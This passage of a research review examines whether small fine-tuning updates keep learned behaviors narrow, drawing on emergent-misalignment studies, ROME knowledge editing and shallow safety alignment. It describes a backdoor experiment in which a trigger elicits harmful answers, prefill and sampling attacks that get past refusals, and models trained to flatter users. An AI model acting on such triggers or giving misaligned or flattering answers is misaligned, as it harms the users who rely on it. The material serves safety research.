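Each model gave 800 answers, which is too few to reliably distinguish rank 1 from rank 8 or rank 8 from rank 32. By the sample-size formula, those comparisons would need about 1,400 and 1,700 answers per model, respectively, even if all the answers were independent. The difference between 10.4 percent at rank 1 and 1.3 percent at rank 64 is too large to be explained by the sampling of answers, but repeating the runs could still change it.

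Drake and Eberstadt also tried to test the effect of the update's norm by repeating full SFT with a penalty on how far the weights moved from their starting values.

| Strength of penalty | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0% | 99% |

They conclude that the large norm of the full update doesn't explain why it failed to cause broad misalignment. The data support only a weaker conclusion, because even the mildest penalty removed most of the insecure coding. If a model has barely learned a behavior, its answers to other kinds of questions can't show how far that behavior would spread. The experiment also started from a model with almost no broad misalignment, so it couldn't test whether a smaller update would reduce it.

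Full fine-tuning on insecure code had almost no effect in Qwen, but Drake and Eberstadt note that it caused broad misalignment in GPT-4o when Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it. In Drake and Eberstadt's own runs on Gemma-2 27B, training doubled the rate of insecure code to about 21 percent, but misalignment reached only 1.7 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for the control.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Misalignment rose with LoRA rank across ranks 4, 16 and 128, although there was only one run for each combination of settings. After full fine-tuning on harmful data, 17 to 37 percent of answers were misaligned in each of the 24 runs. Taken alone, these results seem to support the inference, but the higher ranks may have learned the harmful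 behavior more thoroughly, so the comparison has to account for how much each model learned.

### Comparing updates that learned equally well

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, came closest to a fair test. They are a different team from the one that measured sparse RL updates. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 2,048 examples of unsafe medical advice, using LoRA at eight ranks from 1 to 256 and full fine-tuning. They kept α at twice the rank, so the scaling factor stayed the same. They measured how often the model gave unsafe advice on new medical questions and in five other domains: extreme sports, cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social life.

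They also trained at many learning rates, which produced models that had learned the behavior to different degrees. This made it possible to compare updates of different sizes at the same rate of unsafe medical advice. In each domain, the results fell close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate in the new domain) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate in the training domain)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where rates are close to a limit and can't move much further toward it.

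If the line had the made-up values a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions would do so for 31 percent of questions in the new domain, and a model at 90 percent on medical questions would be at 61 percent. A weaker update would lower both rates and leave the model on the line, while a narrower update would put it below the line, with less unsafe advice in the new domain for the same medical rate.

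In all five domains, the line's slope for every LoRA rank was within 0.13 of its slope for full fine-tuning. So rank did not have a large effect in this setting, though it could have had a small one. In the made-up example, raising the slope by 0.13 would change the 61 percent to 67 percent.

The learning rates also give some evidence about the norm, because a lower rate generally produces a shorter update. Lower rates moved models down the same line, reducing unsafe advice in the new domains mainly by reducing it in medicine, as expected from the first-order rule.

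Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues used weight decay as a further test and again found slopes that differed by at most 0.13. Weight decay is a weak test of update size because it pulls weights toward zero instead of toward their starting values. Also, with 128 training steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, even the strongest setting would shrink the weights by only about 0.01 percent.

Which layers they trained mattered more. They restricted some updates to the first three or last three layers of the network. Within each standard transformer model, these two updates can change the same number of weights, but their effects spread differently. When they trained on medical advice and tested on home repair, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. With the five models pooled, the early layers had the higher slope in all ten pairs of training and test domains. Within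 single models, they had the higher slope in 48 of 50 comparisons.

Whether a smaller update gave narrower or broader behavior depended on which layers it changed. In Olmo-3 7B, trained on medical advice and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for an update to the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three layers. Once the model had learned the behavior well, updating only the late layers gave less unsafe advice elsewhere than updating every layer, at the same rate of unsafe advice in the training domain.

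*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) also found that updates with similar norms can change a model's predictions by very different amounts. In RL training on mathematics, the researchers allowed only some of LoRA's parameters to change. Updates to randomly chosen parameters hardly altered the model's predictions, while updates to carefully selected ones altered them much more. The researchers measured predictions on mathematics problems, so they tested how strongly the updates acted but not how broadly.

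The medical experiment compares ranks on only one model, one training topic and one seed. Its absolute rates also depended on how the answers were judged. The main judge labeled 25.4 percent of the medical and home-repair answers unsafe, while 4.3 percent of the same answers counted as misaligned under Betley and colleagues' stricter rules. The relationship between domains was similar under both sets of rules.

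A bigger gap is that all six domains consist of requests for advice. Only the topic changes, and Askin and colleagues found that misalignment carries over most easily when the task stays the same. Drake and Eberstadt tested transfer between less similar tasks, from programming to open-ended conversation. Li, Dai and colleagues found that this kind of difference matters. When they changed the format of training data but kept the content the same, such as by rewriting advice as code, misalignment changed substantially, and the code versions caused about half as much.

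So both results could be right. Rank may hardly matter when the test questions resemble the training questions in form, but may matter more when the model can learn the task in a way that doesn't affect conversation. Nobody has tested this directly. A direct test would need to apply the matched comparison that Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues used to insecure code in the 32-billion-weight model, with several seeds at each rank.

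### Harmless data and safety training

Misalignment might be a special case, since pretrained models were trained on many examples of bad behavior, which fine-tuning can bring out. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues also studied excessive agreement with the user, which spread even more readily than unsafe advice. Models trained to flatter users on legal questions did so about as often on financial, medical, security and sports questions. The spread was almost the same whether the update was in the early or the late layers.

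They also ran a harmless test, training Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and testing it on other kinds of text and in other languages. The same improvement on the training task came with a larger improvement on the unfamiliar tests when the update was to early layers than when it was to late ones. The location of an update therefore matters for harmless behavior too, though this experiment did not vary rank.

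The kind of training data can also affect how broadly a harmless update changes a model's behavior. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The political shift faded on less closely related questions, but it still affected the models' behavior on a test of gender bias. Training on documents that presented claims about subjects such as factory farming changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related questions or later tasks. These experiments did not vary the size of the update either.

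The evidence on refusals is weaker. Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the rank of the safety-training update but tested only requests close to the training data. Mou and colleagues tested less familiar jailbreaks, but their LoRA and fully fine-tuned models refused harmless requests at different rates, so the two methods had not taught the same behavior equally well. A fair test would match the models' refusal rates on familiar harmful requests and their acceptance rates on familiar harmless ones, then compare the models in other languages, in long conversations and in tasks that use software tools.

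## Small updates that stay narrow

Some small updates have narrow effects. The clearest examples come from knowledge editing, which is meant to change one fact in a trained model and leave the rest alone. For instance, someone might want a model to say the Louvre is in Rome without changing its answers about other museums.

### Editing a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, which edits a fact by making a rank-1 change to one matrix, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find the right matrix, they scrambled the subject's name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored the model's original activations one place at a time to see which brought back the correct answer. Feedforward layers in the middle of the network were especially important at the last token of the subject's name. ROME treats one of these layers as a lookup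 table. The activations entering its matrix W are a key, k, that identifies the subject, and the output Wk is a value that encodes facts about the subject.

An edit has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k*, by averaging the activations over short random texts that end with the subject's name.
2. Find a value, v*, that makes the model give the new answer but barely changes how it continues "[subject] is a".
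3. Change W so that it turns k* into v* while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that describes which directions are common among ordinary keys. For any other key k, the output moves by this share of the intended change:

share = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This is the carry-over formula for a gradient step with C⁻¹ added, which gives less weight to directions that many keys share. In the two-weight example, the shortest update for (10, 3) affected (10, 0) 92 percent as much as it affected (10, 3). If C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, that figure falls to 10 percent. The narrower update is (0.03, 0.9), which is about three times as long, with a norm of 0.90 instead of 0.29.

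Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that a model initially considers unlikely. They used three main scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts.
- The neighborhood score measures specificity. It is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still the more probable one.

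One edit changes the model's answer for the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. A neighborhood prompt then tests whether the model still gives French as Montesquieu's native language. The table shows results in percent for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
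| Fine-tuning one layer, with a cap on how far each weight moves | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The two fine-tuning rows support the inference that a small update produces a narrow behavior. Capping the weight changes halved the paraphrase score and protected most of the neighboring facts, while efficacy stayed near 100 percent. But efficacy only measures how often the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, so two edits can both score 100 percent even if one is much stronger. The capped edit could therefore be weaker rather than narrower.

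ROME's result is harder to reconcile with the inference that a small update means a narrow behavior. Its update has rank one, the lowest possible, but it generalized to paraphrases at least as well as uncapped fine-tuning and preserved neighboring facts about as well as capped fine-tuning.

### Too narrow and too broad at once

Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer to a reworded question that asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer takes a second edit.

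Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also name Prince as the brother's sibling and change its answer about the professions of Prince's siblings, but still give the same answer about who Prince's mother is. They counted only successful edits, and only test questions for which the model gave the relevant facts correctly before the edit.

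After GPT-2 XL was edited with ROME, its accuracy was 26.5 percent on facts that followed logically from the edit and about 38 percent on questions that combined the edited fact with another one. These scores suggest the edits were too narrow. The edits were also too broad, because accuracy was only 37.6 percent on facts about the same subject that should not have changed, which the unedited model would have answered correctly.

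Even when an edited model gets an implied fact wrong, the edit has often changed its answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's errors in each of three models. The model gave its original answer in only 20.5 to 27 percent of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or avoided the question with words like "unknown".

The models could also work out more of a new fact's consequences than they did after editing. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that", the 7-billion-weight LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than it did with ROME. The edit had changed an association without triggering the reasoning that the model could apply to the same fact in a prompt.

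Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found a different side effect, which they call "loud facts". After an edit made a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre could also make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". To measure this, they put the edited statement in front of each of CounterFact's neighborhood prompts. Adding the statement lowered the neighborhood score of GPT-J edited with ROME from 79 to 33 percent. The unedited model's score fell less, from 83 to 63 percent.

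ROME's key helps explain both kinds of failure. It identifies the Louvre, but not whether the question is about its location, architect or opening hours. Whenever the name produces that key, the layer adds the same change to its output, and later layers have to determine where it is relevant. Such an edit can disrupt many answers in texts that mention the subject while having almost no effect on other texts. In support of this account, *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that ROME and similar methods did much worse when several edits shared a subject than when each had its own.

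Knowledge editing has done no better in more recent evaluations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After an edit about Darrieux's mother tongue, the models tended to answer "English" even when the prompt ended in "is not". They did so even when the edit itself said that her mother tongue was not English. All nine methods also did much worse when the researchers asked the models whether the new fact was true or false. Liu and colleagues conclude that edits probably work through shortcuts that tie a name to an answer. Negation is a severe test, because "is not" leaves many continuations open and might draw out the most prominent answer even in an unedited model, but the true-or-false questions avoid this problem.

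*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) likewise reports that editing has limited effectiveness under realistic conditions. The scores used to compare editing methods are also in doubt. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) found that changing the metric, or the number of facts edited at once, can change which method ranks best. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) examined questions from a popular test of whether edits leave other facts unchanged. Only about 33 percent of the reference answers matched the answers Llama-3-8B gave before any edit. On the other questions, a wrong answer after an edit may reflect an error the model was already making.

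### Safety in the first few tokens

Edits to single facts are a long way from training a model to behave safely. A closer case is the finding in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The researchers compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base versions on 330 harmful requests. They paired each request x with a harmful answer y from another model. At each position k in that answer, they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token:

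D(k) = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

This narrowness also showed in what the models wrote. When a reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2 continued it harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases, and with 40 tokens, in 57.0 percent. A large share of the continuations were still not harmful, so safety training had some influence even after 40 tokens, but much less than at the start.

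The opening words of a refusal can make a model look safe even without safety training. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1 percent. The base model had already learned how refusals usually continue, so safety training could get most of its effect by making the first words of a refusal more likely.

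Little in the training data would have taught the models more than that. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RL, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal will rarely produce a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that a model tends to continue a reply in the way it began. Where this tendency is strong, predictions at later positions have only small gradients with respect to the weights, so most of the learning happens near the start.

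The researchers then trained Llama-2 to refuse even after it had started a harmful answer. They used 256 safety examples, about half of which contained up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. To protect the model's other behavior, they added ordinary requests paired with the original model's answers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful continuation after 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
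| Harmful continuation after 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Success of attacks that add optimized text to a request | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Success of attacks that vary how the model samples its replies | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| General knowledge score | 46.3% | 46.6% |

The first two tests closely resemble the new training data, but the two attacks do not, so the improvement extended beyond the situation the researchers trained for. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, but that alone wouldn't prove the model was safer, because KL divergence measures the size of a change and not its direction. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove the deeper refusals.

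If refusals depend on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens should protect the refusals during later training. The researchers tested this by penalizing changes to the model's predictions, much more strongly for the first five tokens of a reply. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 4.6 percent of test requests with the penalty and 88.9 percent without it. On a harmless task, grade-school mathematics, fine-tuning brought Llama-2 to 37.4 percent accuracy with the penalty and 41.7 percent without it, while Gemma did equally well either way.

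Diffusion language models can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, so for them "early" means the first steps of writing rather than the first words. *A2D* (2025) applied the same kind of measurement and found that the effect of safety training faded over these steps, whatever order the models used. In contrast, *SAVeR²* (2026) trained reasoning models for safety, and their predictions differed from the base model's throughout their answers to safety prompts but hardly at all on general ones, which is usually what developers want.

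### Training that limits the spread

Developers can also deliberately try to keep a behavior narrow. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for ways to let a model learn a narrow task without misbehaving elsewhere. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with rank-32 LoRA on four kinds of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. An ideal method would leave misalignment high on new questions from the training domain and near zero on general questions.

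One method adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · KL divergence from the original model

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and both terms use the fine-tuning examples. Another method mixes in harmless examples from a general instruction dataset, which make up 5 percent of the training data. In a refined version, Kaczér and colleagues picked harmless answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. They used misaligned models trained on the other domains, to imitate a case where the harmful data are new.

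The table averages the results across the four domains. All figures are percentages of answers.

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training domain | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The mixed-in examples clearly narrowed the behavior. The models gave as many misaligned answers to questions in the training domain as they did with no defense, but very few to general questions. The KL penalty reduced misalignment even in the training domain, by almost half, so part of its benefit came from weaker learning. A penalty on changes to the model's internal activations barely changed misalignment on either kind of question.

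To test whether these defenses also interfere with learning harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues trained models on several. In one, the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols to between 30 and 38 percent. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0 or 1 percent, no better than before training. Adding random harmless examples instead barely affected learning, and accuracy reached between 28.5 and 38.2 percent.

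On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the model trained with the penalty scored slightly higher than the one trained without it (44.6 percent, compared with 41.6). The penalty seems to hurt performance most when the new task contradicts what the original model would do. This is expected, because the penalty applies to the same examples the model is supposed to learn from. A penalty on separate prompts would oppose the task less directly.

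Each figure comes from a single run, except those for RL, which the team tested separately. The test of breadth is also limited to eight general questions in three formats, so a model that passes it could still misbehave on questions unlike both those and the harmless examples.

Training examples that show when a behavior should not occur can make it much narrower. In another experiment, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. The model then gave harmful answers to 90.9 percent of test requests with the trigger and 7.6 percent of those without it. Training on harmful answers without the refusals had led the model to give harmful answers to 88.9 percent of requests without the trigger.

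### What the narrow cases have in common

In each of these cases, the update's reach is narrow for a more specific reason than its size. ROME's edit depends on a key that few texts produce. Ordinary safety training concentrates on the start of a reply because its examples show refusals there. The trigger experiment and the mixed-in examples include cases where the behavior must not appear, so a broad change would raise the training loss.

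Low rank alone can't account for the difference, because removing the refusal direction is also a rank-1 change and it affects requests on many subjects and in many languages. The key for the Louvre matters mainly when a text mentions the Louvre. A large update can also stay narrow, as Drake and Eberstadt's full SFT run on insecure code did.

A narrow behavior may even need a larger update than a broad one. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026) as finding that general misalignment takes a smaller weight change, measured by its norm, than misalignment confined to one domain, and is also more stable. A KL penalty could confine the misalignment to one domain, but the misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty. In the two-weight example, the narrower update was also the larger one.

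Some small updates in these cases did produce narrow behaviors, but there is little evidence that the behaviors were narrow because the updates were small. The main exception is the capped fine-tuning of GPT-J, and even there the cap may have made the edit weaker rather than narrower. To predict where a trained behavior will stop, it is more useful to look at what all the training examples have in common than at the size of the update. Refusal examples that cover hundreds of subjects are unlikely to teach a model to refuse on only one of them. But if every example is in English, or every refusal comes in the first sentence, the training does nothing to prevent the model from learning to refuse only in English or only in the first sentence, whether the update is large or small.
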